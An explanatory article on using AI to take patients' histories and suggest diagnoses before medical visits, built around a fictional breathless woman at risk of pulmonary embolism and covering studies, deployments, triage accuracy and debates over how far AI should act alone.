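# Dividing Clinical Judgement When AI Takes the History and Suggests Diagnoses

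## How a medical visit begins and where AI enters it

AI intake is the use of software to question patients before a medical visit and pass their answers to a clinician. Intake means gathering a patient's complaint and history before the clinician sees the patient, and receptionists, nurses and paper forms have long done part of it. The newer systems hold a written or spoken conversation with the patient and turn it into a summary for the clinician, called the AI report, which in some services also lists conditions that could explain the symptoms. Some systems also advise the patient on how soon and where to seek care. Each of these outputs contains a medical judgement that a nurse or doctor used to make while talking to the patient, and these are quite different kinds of judgement. Following one patient through a visit makes them easier to tell apart.

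### From complaint to decision

The patient in this example is a fictional 52-year-old woman who has been short of breath for a week. Her left calf is also swollen and tender. She thinks she has pulled a muscle, sees no link with her breathing, and will mention the calf only if somebody asks. The diagnosis not to miss is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that travels, usually from a deep vein in the leg, to the arteries of the lung and blocks them. It can kill quickly, but blood thinners work well against it if started in time.

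The visit begins with a booking. Someone, perhaps the patient herself on a web form, gives the reason for the visit in a few words, and clinic staff will think differently about "breathless" than about "wants an inhaler". Next comes triage, which means deciding how urgently she needs care, and where. A nurse who hears about a week's breathlessness from a woman talking in full sentences might offer an appointment in two days. A nurse who also hears about her swollen calf would send her to hospital the same day. Giving her the two-day appointment would be undertriage, which means rating a problem as less urgent than it is. To avoid this, triage staff learn red flags, the symptoms or facts that point to a dangerous condition and that they must ask about, such as one-sided leg swelling in a breathless patient.

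The history is what the patient reports about symptoms, past illness, medicines, family and circumstances. While taking it, the clinician is constantly choosing which answers to pursue and when to stop. A clinician who suspects asthma will ask about wheezing and pollen, while one who suspects a blood clot will ask about long journeys, recent operations and the legs. These suspicions also guide the physical examination. A clinician who has asthma in mind will listen to the patient's chest but may not examine the legs.

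This produces the differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Hers might list chest infection, asthma, heart failure, anaemia and pulmonary embolism. The ranking depends on judging how probable each condition is and how bad it would be to miss it. An embolism can rank near the top because of the harm in missing it, even when its probability alone would not put it there.

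Then the clinician chooses tests. For a suspected embolism, many doctors use the Wells score, a points system devised by Philip Wells and colleagues. Signs of a clot in a leg vein, at least swelling and tenderness, count for 3 points. The patient gets another 3 if the clinician thinks an embolism is at least as likely as any other explanation. A fast pulse, recent surgery or bed rest, and an earlier clot count for 1.5 points each, and coughing up blood and cancer count for 1 each. In the common two-level version, a patient who scores above 4 goes straight to a CT scan of the lung arteries. A patient who scores 4 or below first has a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment that dissolving clots release.

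If nothing else on the list applies to the 52-year-old, she gets 3 points for the calf finding and 3 for the clinician's opinion that a clot is likely, and the total of 6 is enough for a scan. Without the calf finding, a clinician who favours a chest infection would give her 0, or more probably never work out the score, because they would not have thought of a clot.

The last step is the management plan, which covers the tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up the clinician proposes. The patient's wishes matter more here than in the earlier steps, because blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding, a scan exposes her to radiation, and she may have a preference about staying overnight in an emergency department.

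### Why so much hangs on the history

In 1975 the British physician John Hampton and colleagues tried to measure how much each step of a visit contributes to the diagnosis. Doctors seeing 80 new outpatients wrote down a diagnosis after the referral letter and the history, again after the examination, and again after the tests. The first diagnosis matched the one they finally accepted in 66 patients. The examination changed the diagnosis in seven patients, and laboratory tests changed it in another seven. In 1992 Michael Peterson and colleagues repeated the study in the United States, also with 80 outpatients, and attributed 76% of diagnoses to the history.

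Both studies are small and old, and scans have improved since. Most of their patients had slow-moving problems, so doctors had time to talk to them. A history cannot confirm a pulmonary embolism, but even with better scanners, it largely determines whether anyone looks for one.

Patients leave things out for ordinary reasons. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) collects much of the evidence. In interviews with 40 patients with complex needs and 17 primary care physicians, participants cited short visits, differing priorities and embarrassment. Among 6,722 emergency patients, the patient's description of the main complaint differed from the physician's in 32.6% of cases; patients gave a median of two symptoms and physicians one. These figures don't show who was right, and a physician may have good reason to deal with the more urgent problem first. But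 when a record has room for only one symptom, another, such as a problem in the calf, can easily be left out.

The wording of questions matters too. In an analysis of 302 consultations that Sorin and Klang cite, patients gave longer descriptions and more distinct symptoms after a general opening question than when the doctor asked them to confirm a problem already on file. Another study, with 224 patients and 20 family physicians, had the physicians ask whether there was "something else" or "anything else" the patient wanted to discuss. With "something else", fewer concerns went unaddressed than in the study's baseline visits, and the visits were no longer. But this wording helps only if the patient thinks of the calf as a concern, so somebody probably has to ask the 52-year-old about legs.

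Routine primary care visits in the United States usually last 15 to 20 minutes, and appointments in Britain and Japan often last ten minutes or less, according to *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a trial of a Google chatbot that helps patients get ready for an appointment. These short visits are the clearest reason to have software take some of the history beforehand. It can question one patient at length without keeping others waiting, and she can answer at home in the evening, with her medicines in front of her.

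### Older tools, and what language models add

In 1949, the Cornell Medical Index gave patients a paper questionnaire of 195 yes-or-no questions to fill in before seeing the doctor. From the 1970s, computer scientists and physicians worked on programs for a later step in the visit, the differential diagnosis. INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, held profiles of several hundred diseases and scored them against the findings a doctor typed in. In a 1982 test on 19 difficult published cases, it identified 25 of 43 diagnoses, while the treating clinicians identified 28 and the experts who had discussed the cases identified 35. DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, followed in the 1980s. Isabel, a British program named after a girl whose doctors missed a dangerous infection, came around the turn of the century and accepted symptoms in free text. All three relied on a clinician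 to take the history first. Symptom checkers then let members of the public answer the questions themselves, and the best known came from Babylon, a London company that collapsed in 2023. In 2015, Hannah Semigran and colleagues tested 23 symptom checkers on 45 written cases. The checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and gave appropriate triage advice in 57%.

Most of these checkers used menus and prepared questions. The patient had to find her symptom in a list, and the program followed branches its makers had set. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to give useful replies. With this kind of program, the patient can describe her symptom in her own words, such as "I have to stop halfway up the stairs." The model can choose its next question based on everything she has said so far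 and write up the conversation for a clinician. It can also propose a differential diagnosis without anyone having built a profile of each disease. One conversation can now cover tasks that used to need a questionnaire, a nurse and a diagnostic program.

A clinic could read all 195 Cornell questions and know what every patient would be asked. It can instruct a language model to ask every breathless patient about leg swelling, but it then has to check that the model does so. A yes-or-no form loses much of what a patient could say, but it cannot change the meaning of an answer by rewording it. A model's summary can, even when it reads fluently. Sorin and Klang give the example of "I think this is anxiety" becoming "Symptoms caused by anxiety".

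### How many patients have already asked an AI

Much of this questioning now happens at home, without a clinic arranging it. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults used them to find out what was causing symptoms, which is a form of differential diagnosis, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a triage decision.

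Other polls give similar figures. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of adults had done so in the past year. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts the share at one in four, based on a Gallup survey from the end of 2025. The questions and dates differ, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of a quarter to a third. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 40 million people worldwide brought healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day in January.

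The 52-year-old is a fairly typical user. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 32% of people aged 50 to 64 used chatbots for health, compared with 44% of those under 30 and 17% of those 65 and over. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest recent increases among adults 45 and older and first-time users. None of these surveys counts visits, so they can't show how many appointments begin with a chatbot. The Gallup survey comes closest. Of those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 59% said one reason was that they like to do their own research before seeing a doctor. More worrying for triage, 14% said that what they learned from AI had kept them from seeing a provider they would otherwise have seen.

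Those who do come may bring a conclusion as well as a symptom. In *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI*, Sim (2026) reports a case described by Ashwin Ramaswamy, a urologist at Mount Sinai in New York. A man waiting for surgery on large bladder stones and an obstructed prostate read up with AI and then wanted to discuss a different procedure, which would have left some of his problems untreated. Similarly, a woman whose chatbot has diagnosed asthma may well book an appointment about asthma.

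### What clinics and health services run

Health systems have put AI at several of these steps, and the largest plans concern triage. NHS England is adding a triage tool called "My NHS GP" to the NHS App, Pulse Today reports. It is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year of the July 2026 announcement and all users of the app by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers and can ask for photos. Accounts differ on whether a clinician always makes the triage decision. In HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), a clinician reviews the tool's summary before the practice contacts the patient. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes two routes: the tool either makes the decision itself by directing the patient to a service, which may be a pharmacy or self-care advice, or gives clinicians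 the information to set priorities.

The evidence for the tool is thin so far. A trial at one rural Sussex practice with 23,000 patients cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026) notes that this figure has not been independently published, and the length of a phone queue does not measure undertriage. Patients can still contact their practice in the traditional ways. An older product, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, already serves more than 200 English practices and practice networks with around three million patients, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. One of its users is GP at Hand, the London practice that used to have Babylon in its name.

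AI is also answering patients' phone calls. Hughes (2026) reported in December, in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, that the North Carolina institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites. A pilot had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. This saves nurses a lot of time, but its safety depends on which calls no longer go directly to them.

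K Health, whose software interviews patients before virtual visits, is the most widespread American supplier of AI history-taking in these accounts. Penn Medicine in Philadelphia has adopted it for virtual primary care, and Cedars-Sinai, Mayo Clinic, Mass General Brigham and Hartford HealthCare use it in similar programmes, according to MedCity News' *Why Penn Medicine Is Deploying AI Agents for Patient Intake* (2026). The software collects symptoms and medical history and places a structured summary in the clinician's usual workflow. K Health's co-founder Ran Shaul compares it to a resident, a doctor in training who presents a case to a senior colleague. Shaul may not have intended this, but the comparison also fits because the software, like a resident, selects what to leave out. Penn promises an option without AI for patients who prefer one, and plans to expand to in-person clinics if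 the virtual service does well.

A shortage of primary care providers drives some of the use of AI at the start of visits. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* describes a Mass General Brigham patient who signed up for online primary care through an AI tool and was among 15,000 patients in the system without a primary care provider. Without an AI interview, such patients may wait a long time for any interview.

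It is hard to establish how many visits now start this way. HIT Consultant reports that K Health's software has powered more than 4 million clinical visits, but that figure does not show how many began with a language model asking the questions. Newer services are much smaller. Hartford's PatientGPT, a chatbot that can access the patient's records and arrange a virtual visit, had held nearly 400 conversations by May 2026, two months after its launch, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026).

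Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, is developing similar tools. Its patient chatbot, Emmie, already helps people prepare for visits. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* describes plans for a visit agenda that combines the patient's questions with the clinician's, along with a diagnosis check for the clinician. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* described intake by Emmie as still only a possibility. Researchers have also tested AI reports with real patients before their appointments. The most important studies are a randomised trial of the PreA chatbot at two hospitals in western China (the Chinese referral trial) and a study of Google's AMIE system with 100 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (the Boston clinic study).

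## Assigning each decision to the patient, the AI, the clinician or the clinic

PreA and AMIE both question patients before an appointment, but they divide the work with the doctor differently. PreA's report gives the specialist suggested diagnoses and tests. AMIE also discusses possible diagnoses with the patient. A clinic that sets up AI intake has to choose who makes each of about eight decisions, and the software's default settings will determine who makes any it overlooks.

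### The decisions in intake and diagnosis

1. What the main problem is. The reason for the visit in the booking system can be wrong. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report that two of the 114 patients who began a conversation in the Boston clinic study really wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart.
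2. What to ask, and when to stop. AMIE generates its questions from its current list of possible diagnoses and the gaps in the patient's account.
3. What is urgent, and which member of staff hears about it. Sorin and Klang imagine a patient who comes about a rash and then mentions breathlessness that began that morning. They suggest that the system should alert the triage clinician before it asks anything more about the rash.
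4. What the summary leaves out. In a study of 100 emergency department notes that Sorin and Klang cite, GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information in 47% of cases. Leaving out too little is a problem as well. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history*, AI collected more history than general practitioners did, but it included things like a sprained ankle with no date. The doctors found sifting through all this so slow that they would not recommend using the AI.
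5. Which conditions the differential diagnosis includes, in what order, and where the list ends.
6. What to tell the patient about possible causes, and when.
7. Which tests to order.
8. Who follows up. Somebody has to read the results and notice if the patient gets worse or doesn't turn up. Two of the 100 patients who completed the AMIE conversation missed their appointments. The researchers checked the charts and found that both had later followed up with their doctor and had come to no harm.

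### Four arrangements

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI only collects the history, and the clinician works out the differential as before, from a summary without diagnoses. Even then, the diagnosis isn't left entirely to the clinician if the system is built like AMIE, which uses possible diagnoses to choose its questions. Those diagnoses still influence the history when the clinician can't see them.

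The AI can also draft diagnoses to show only to the clinician. PreA did this in its reports in the Chinese referral trial. So did g-AMIE in the simulated oversight study, where it withheld medical advice from patients until a physician had approved it. The clinician gets a second opinion and can drop a poor suggestion before it worries the patient. The risk is anchoring, where the clinician stays too close to the first diagnosis they see or think of.

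In the Boston clinic study, the patient and the clinician both saw AMIE's suggested diagnoses. AMIE summarised the history for the patient, invited corrections, and presented possible diagnoses with disclaimers. If the patient asked, it suggested next steps to raise with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript, the list of diagnoses and a summary. AMIE also wrote a full management plan, but the researchers withheld it from both the patient and the clinician.

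Finally, the AI can act alone within a permitted range. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, defines a system as acting alone when it analyses a patient's data without real-time input from a clinician and produces an output for someone to act on, with no requirement that a human review it first. By this definition, the NHS App tool acts alone whenever it sends a patient to a pharmacy without a clinician's review, even though NHS England calls this triage.

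Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a much stricter version in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. An AI for a rural clinic that has lost its physicians would first have to pass the US medical licensing exams, scoring at or above the median of recent human candidates. It would then have to treat a set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing its cases, before getting a time-limited licence for certain tasks. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its licence.

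The table shows who makes each decision. "Operator" means whoever configures the service, which may be the clinic or its supplier.

| Decision | AI collects history only | AI drafts diagnoses for the clinician | AI shows diagnoses to both | AI acts alone within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Patient and AI; clinician confirms | Patient and AI; clinician confirms | Patient and AI; clinician confirms | Patient and AI |
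| What to ask | AI; clinician can add questions | AI; clinician can add questions | AI; clinician can add questions | AI |
| What is urgent | Operator's alert rules, then triage staff | Operator's alert rules, then triage staff | The same, plus the patient, who may act on the list | AI, under the operator's rules |
| What the summary omits | AI; patient can correct it | AI; patient can correct it | AI; patient can correct it | AI; clinician sees it only after a hand-over |
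| Which diagnoses, in what order | Clinician | AI drafts, clinician decides | AI drafts, clinician decides | AI |
| What to tell the patient | Clinician | Clinician | AI first, then clinician | AI |
| Which tests | Clinician and patient | Clinician and patient, after the clinician has seen the list | Clinician and patient, after both have seen the list | AI if its limits allow, otherwise a clinician |
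| Who follows up | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | Whoever the operator names |

Under any of these arrangements, a patient may arrive with a diagnosis from her own chatbot. Nobody at the clinic chose that model, saw its questions or limited its advice, and she may not mention it. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* reports Zocdoc figures that 39% of patients fear their doctor will judge them for using AI, although 77% of doctors feel positive about patients using it. Douglas Spotts, a family doctor in Pennsylvania, first asks patients what they would like to talk about, then what they have looked at online or heard from influencers or AI.

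An intake system could ask this too. It should then record "asthma" as the patient's own explanation, as Sorin and Klang recommend for a suspected side effect of a medicine. The clinician can discuss the chatbot's suggestion without vouching for it. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* makes the same point about therapists discussing tools their patients chose.

### Decisions that move without anyone noticing

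The AI chooses the questions, so it largely determines what the clinician will know. In the Boston clinic study, physicians who reviewed the conversations rated the family history inadequate in four of 98 cases and judged its omission acceptable in 43. Those physicians had the transcripts, but a clinician who reads only a summary with no family history can't tell whether the AI failed to ask or the patient had nothing to report. The difference could matter for the 52-year-old woman with the swollen calf, because blood clots run in some families. It would also be dangerous for her summary to say "no leg swelling" if nobody had asked her about it. Sorin and Klang therefore want summaries to list unanswered questions and to record a symptom as denied only if the patient denied it.

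The patient checks the summary, and she does this well for facts she knows firsthand. In another of Sorin and Klang's invented cases, the AI's summary dates a patient's tiredness to a change of shift three weeks earlier, and the patient corrects it to several months. But the woman with the swollen calf could approve a summary that doesn't mention her leg, because every sentence in it is true and she thinks the leg is irrelevant. Patients who struggle to edit text also need another way to make corrections, such as by voice, and the clinic must make sure corrections reach the clinician.

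Clinicians move from gathering facts to verifying them. The ten who saw the most patients in the Boston study described this change and mostly welcomed it, because it left more of the visit for counselling and treatment decisions. They compared AMIE's reports to the work of a third-year medical student. The physicians who supervised the conversations were also positive, but they warned against overreliance and anchoring. Checking each line of a summary with the patient will catch a wrong date but won't reveal a symptom the summary omits, so the clinician still has to ask some open questions.

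The clinic operating the AI also makes medical decisions when it chooses settings that look technical. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent care in which the AI was not confident enough to give a recommendation in 21% of cases. Whoever sets that confidence threshold decides how uncertain a recommendation can be before the AI withholds it. The clinic can also limit how many diagnoses the AI lists. AMIE put the final diagnosis first in 56% of the Boston cases, in its top three in 75%, and in its top seven in 90%. If the clinic had cut the list to three to save reading time, it would have removed the right diagnosis for 15 of the 98 patients.

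The model can also change. The Boston researchers switched to a faster one halfway through their study because of delays, and a supplier may switch models without the clinic asking. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussion paper on generative AI devices, published in August 2026, raises this problem, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of such devices, advises them to negotiate a fixed model version and notice of any changes. A clinic could ask its supplier for the same.

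### The breathless patient under two arrangements

The table below follows the 52-year-old woman through two services, one in which the AI only collects the history and one in which it also shows diagnoses to her and the clinician. The clinic has told the AI to ask every breathless patient about leg swelling. The last row shows what could happen if the AI doesn't ask.

| Decision | AI collects history only | AI shows diagnoses to both |
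|---|---|---|
| Main problem | She types "breathless for a week". | The same. |
| What to ask | The AI asks about her legs. She mentions the calf and says she has pulled a muscle. | The same. |
| What is urgent | The clinic's alert rule sends both symptoms to a triage nurse during the interview. The nurse sends her to hospital that day. | The same, but she may also see "pulmonary embolism" on her screen before the nurse calls. She may be frightened, or go to hospital sooner. |
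| What the summary omits | She checks that it says "left calf swollen and tender; patient suspects a pulled muscle". | The same. |
| Which diagnoses | The hospital doctor makes the list and puts embolism near the top. | The doctor starts from the AI's list and has to decide whether the order is right. |
| What to tell her | The doctor explains the possible clot after examining her. | The AI has already told her about it, and the doctor explains how likely it is. |
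| Which tests | The doctor finds the calf signs, scores her 6 on the Wells score and orders a scan. | The same, unless the AI's ranking has changed the doctor's opinion of how likely a clot is. |
| Who follows up | The hospital doctor reads the scan, and her clinic checks that she went. | The same. |
| If the AI never asks about her legs | She keeps her appointment in two days. The clinician may still ask about her legs while working out what could be wrong. | She and the clinician both see a list headed by chest infection. She may feel reassured and delay her visit, and the clinician has less reason to look at her legs. |

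When the AI asks the right question, the two arrangements work about equally well. If it misses that question, the shared list reflects the incomplete history, and two people see that list instead of one. The list might still include embolism if the history doesn't mention her calf, because breathlessness alone is a reason to consider it. Seeing embolism listed could prompt either of them to think of her legs. Both arrangements also depend on the alert. AMIE's conversations in Boston took place up to five days before the appointment, and waiting that long would be dangerous for her.

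### Arguments over who should make the diagnosis

The American Medical Association (AMA) accepts that technology and patients will take over some of a physician's tasks. But the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) leaves physicians responsible for weighing evidence, uncertainty and competing risks in light of what each patient wants, as they would when deciding whether to scan or treat someone for a suspected embolism.

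Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, ask whether medical AI can be an epistemic authority, roughly a source whose judgement others have good reason to accept as knowledge. They argue that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, and that medical AI uses a different method. If they are right, high accuracy alone would not give an AI a doctor's authority.

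When two equally experienced physicians disagree, they can explain their reasoning to each other and find the mistake, but a physician who disagrees with an algorithm has no clear way to tell how much weight its suggestion deserves, according to arguments collected in *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*. Language models have weakened this argument somewhat because they give reasons on request, although those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Philosophers also disagree about how much explanation matters. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* describes Chan's argument that care suffers if nobody can explain a decision to the patient, and London's reply that doctors often act without a full causal explanation and that proven reliability can matter more.

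London's reply leads towards giving AI more of the decision. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla take that view much further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks, including drawing out medical information and making a differential diagnosis. They add that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, a human who corrects it will probably make the results worse.

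Emanuel explains the reasoning to Southwick in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, making one mistake in 1,000 patients. A doctor who catches that mistake but wrongly overrules two of the 999 correct answers adds more errors than they remove. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the essay's main evidence for this, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that combining humans and AI improved results when the humans were better to begin with, and worsened them when the AI was better.

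The argument is weakest on whether AI is already consistently better with real patients. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, as the four authors acknowledge. In the Boston clinic study, reviewers who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE ran on 2025 models in that study, so newer ones might do better. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raises an objection that better models wouldn't necessarily remove. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the trial's main outcome. Two of the essay's authors also have a financial stake. Neal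 Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

In my view the better argument for AI acting alone is about access, but this needs a patient who would otherwise see nobody.

 

Bergman points out that AI assistance lets existing clinicians see only so many more patients, while AI that handles some cases alone adds capacity. The clinician shortage affects big cities too. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School could not find a Boston practice taking new patients when a colleague asked for a recommendation, according to The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026). Human care, the baseline for judging AI, also carries serious risk. Topol (2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors permanently disable or kill nearly 800,000 Americans a year.

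A patient in an intake service usually has an appointment already, so she gains less from an AI that decides alone. Her clinician can also examine her, so the clinician may have good reason to overrule an AI that has only read her answers.

### Tests for choosing an arrangement

A clinic can ask four questions about each of its own decisions without settling this argument for all of medicine.

Who should make a decision depends partly on whether someone could undo an error. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA's non-binding discussion paper would rate AI functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. In the FDA paper's examples, as reported by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though it is only information, and adding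 "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. Telling the 52-year-old to rest her leg at home could kill her, whereas an unnecessary blood test costs some money and causes some discomfort.

This test can give different results for the same task in different settings. Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham, interviewed in Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), counts summarising among the low-risk jobs he would give to AI. That seems right for a visit note that the doctor checks from memory, but is less convincing for an intake summary, which may be all that a triage nurse reads.

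When a diagnosis depends on examination findings, such as tenderness to touch, a heart murmur or an oxygen reading, the AI's list can only be provisional. A chatbot can ask whether a calf is swollen, but it cannot press on the leg to check for tenderness along the deep veins, which is needed for the 3 points the Wells score gives for leg signs.

Each assignment should depend partly on how quickly the person who receives the AI's output can check it. A clinician can confirm when a symptom began by asking one question, and more easily if the summary links to the patient's own words. Checking a list of seven diagnoses takes longer. A patient usually can't check such a list at all, which is why the FDA paper suggests that patient-facing functions may belong in a higher risk category. This is a reason not to show patients diagnoses before a clinician has seen them, unless the benefit to the patient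 is clear.

The person who answers for a decision should have the time, information and power to change it. In the Boston study, when a resident saw the patient, the researchers sent AMIE's transcript to the resident and not to the senior physician who oversaw the final plan, because residents worked with different seniors unpredictably. The senior physician therefore had to rely on the resident to pass on anything important. Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* held themselves accountable even though they did not fully control how the AI worked. If only the clinic's managers can change an alert threshold, they should answer for where it is set. Bergman also wants the institution to test the system on its own patients, because a supplier's good results may not carry over.

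For the breathless woman, these tests favour different arrangements for different decisions. The AI can alert a nurse on its own, because the nurse can check the alert in a minute and false alarms do little harm unless there are so many that staff start to ignore them. It should not be able to send her to a pharmacy on its own, because a mistake could be fatal and nobody would be there to notice it. The clinician should make the diagnosis, because someone has to examine her leg, and the AI's list is at most a draft.

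## Choosing which patients the AI interviews and how it takes the history

### Who may enter

In their Boston clinic study, Brodeur and colleagues tried to keep emergencies away from the AI. They accepted adults who had booked an urgent care appointment about a single complaint and whom the clinic's triage staff had judged not to need emergency care. Patients also had to be registered with the clinic, use its online portal, have English listed as their main language and own a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded anyone known to be pregnant or coming about their mental health.

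Some of these rules had more to do with the study than with medicine. Patients needed a computer because a physician watched every conversation through a shared screen, so a clinic that supervises differently could let people use their phones. The hospital's ethics board excluded pregnant patients, though there are also medical reasons for caution, since pregnancy makes blood clots more likely and limits the choice of scans and medicines. The researchers left out mental health complaints because earlier simulations had not tested AMIE on them.

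The participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of its urgent care visits, while 51% of the participants were under 50. Even so, roughly 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients took longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long medication lists and complicated histories. These patients have the most history to collect, so a service that excludes them loses much of its potential benefit. Voice input, or a relative who answers for them, would help more of them take part, and PreA accepted both. Sorin and Klang add that when a caregiver answers, the summary should say who reported each symptom.

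Limiting AI interviews to English makes the conversations easier for staff to check, but patients who can't be interviewed in English must then give their history in a short appointment, perhaps without an interpreter. Sorin and Klang suggest letting patients check the summary in their own language while the clinician receives a translation, with a trained interpreter available if needed. They cite research on children's emergency visits in which a smaller share of errors was potentially harmful with professional interpreters than with informal interpreters or none.

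The one-complaint rule simplifies a study because researchers can compare the AI's list with one final diagnosis, but a clinic can't reliably enforce the rule at booking. The 52-year-old with the swollen calf would pass, because she books about her breathing and doesn't count her calf as a complaint. The two Boston patients whose real concerns differed from their charts also passed, and the researchers had to exclude them after the chat had begun, one for a concern related to pregnancy and the other for one related to mental health. So the AI needs a way to hand a patient over to staff at any point. Sorin and Klang also recommend that the AI ask what else is troubling the patient before it asks many detailed questions about the first symptom.

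An on-screen warning does not keep emergencies out either. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI symptom assessment in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. Participants were instructed not to use it in an emergency. Of those who stated their plans both before and after the assessment, 9.4% had planned beforehand to seek emergency care. The tool advised 12.7% of all participants to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance.

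### Who sends the patient to urgent care

The Portuguese tool gave its advice directly to patients, who decided whether to follow it. Patients may not follow the advice even when it is right. The tool recommended emergency care to one patient with pneumonia and another with a suspected wrist fracture. Both had already planned to go to an emergency department, but one saw a primary care doctor instead and the other saw a specialist.

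In Boston, staff made the decision before the conversation, and the supervising physician could stop the chat if they saw a risk of harm. No participant went from the chat to emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE sends the right people there. In one conversation the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in another the supervisor told the patient when to seek emergency care.

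If the AI alerts staff during the interview, as in Sorin and Klang's example of the patient with a rash, the clinic decides beforehand which answers trigger the alert, who receives it and how. Patients must be able to get urgent help without finishing the interview or approving the summary. An alert leaves the decision to a clinician, who can phone the patient and ask more, but it only works while someone is on duty. If the 52-year-old answers the questions at nine in the evening and the nurse starts at eight the next morning, the alert could wait eleven hours. Outside staffed hours, the AI itself has to tell her to go to hospital, and the clinic should check in the morning that she went.

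### How often chatbots underrate emergencies

The best-known test of this in 2026 is Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues' *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which examined OpenAI's consumer health service within days of its launch in January. Clinicians wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added test results or examination findings. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether the text included false reassurance (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious) or false alarm. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 texts, for a total of 960 responses. In each response, the chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department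 now.

The AI recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. It recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to cases that patients could have monitored at home.

The 52% figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such error in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. It seems to have had trouble with emergencies that depend on how an illness is developing.

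The test also covered a problem closer to the 52-year-old's, a suspected clot in a leg vein. Ramaswamy and colleagues classed it as borderline, meaning that doctors could reasonably choose either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. When the choice in borderline cases was between care within 24 to 48 hours and the emergency department, the chatbot chose the slower option 73% of the time. Adding a friend's or relative's opinion to borderline cases raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. The 52-year-old supplies a reassuring opinion herself when she says she has pulled a muscle. Her breathlessness makes her case more urgent than a swollen calf alone, but the system will rate it that way only if it connects the two symptoms.

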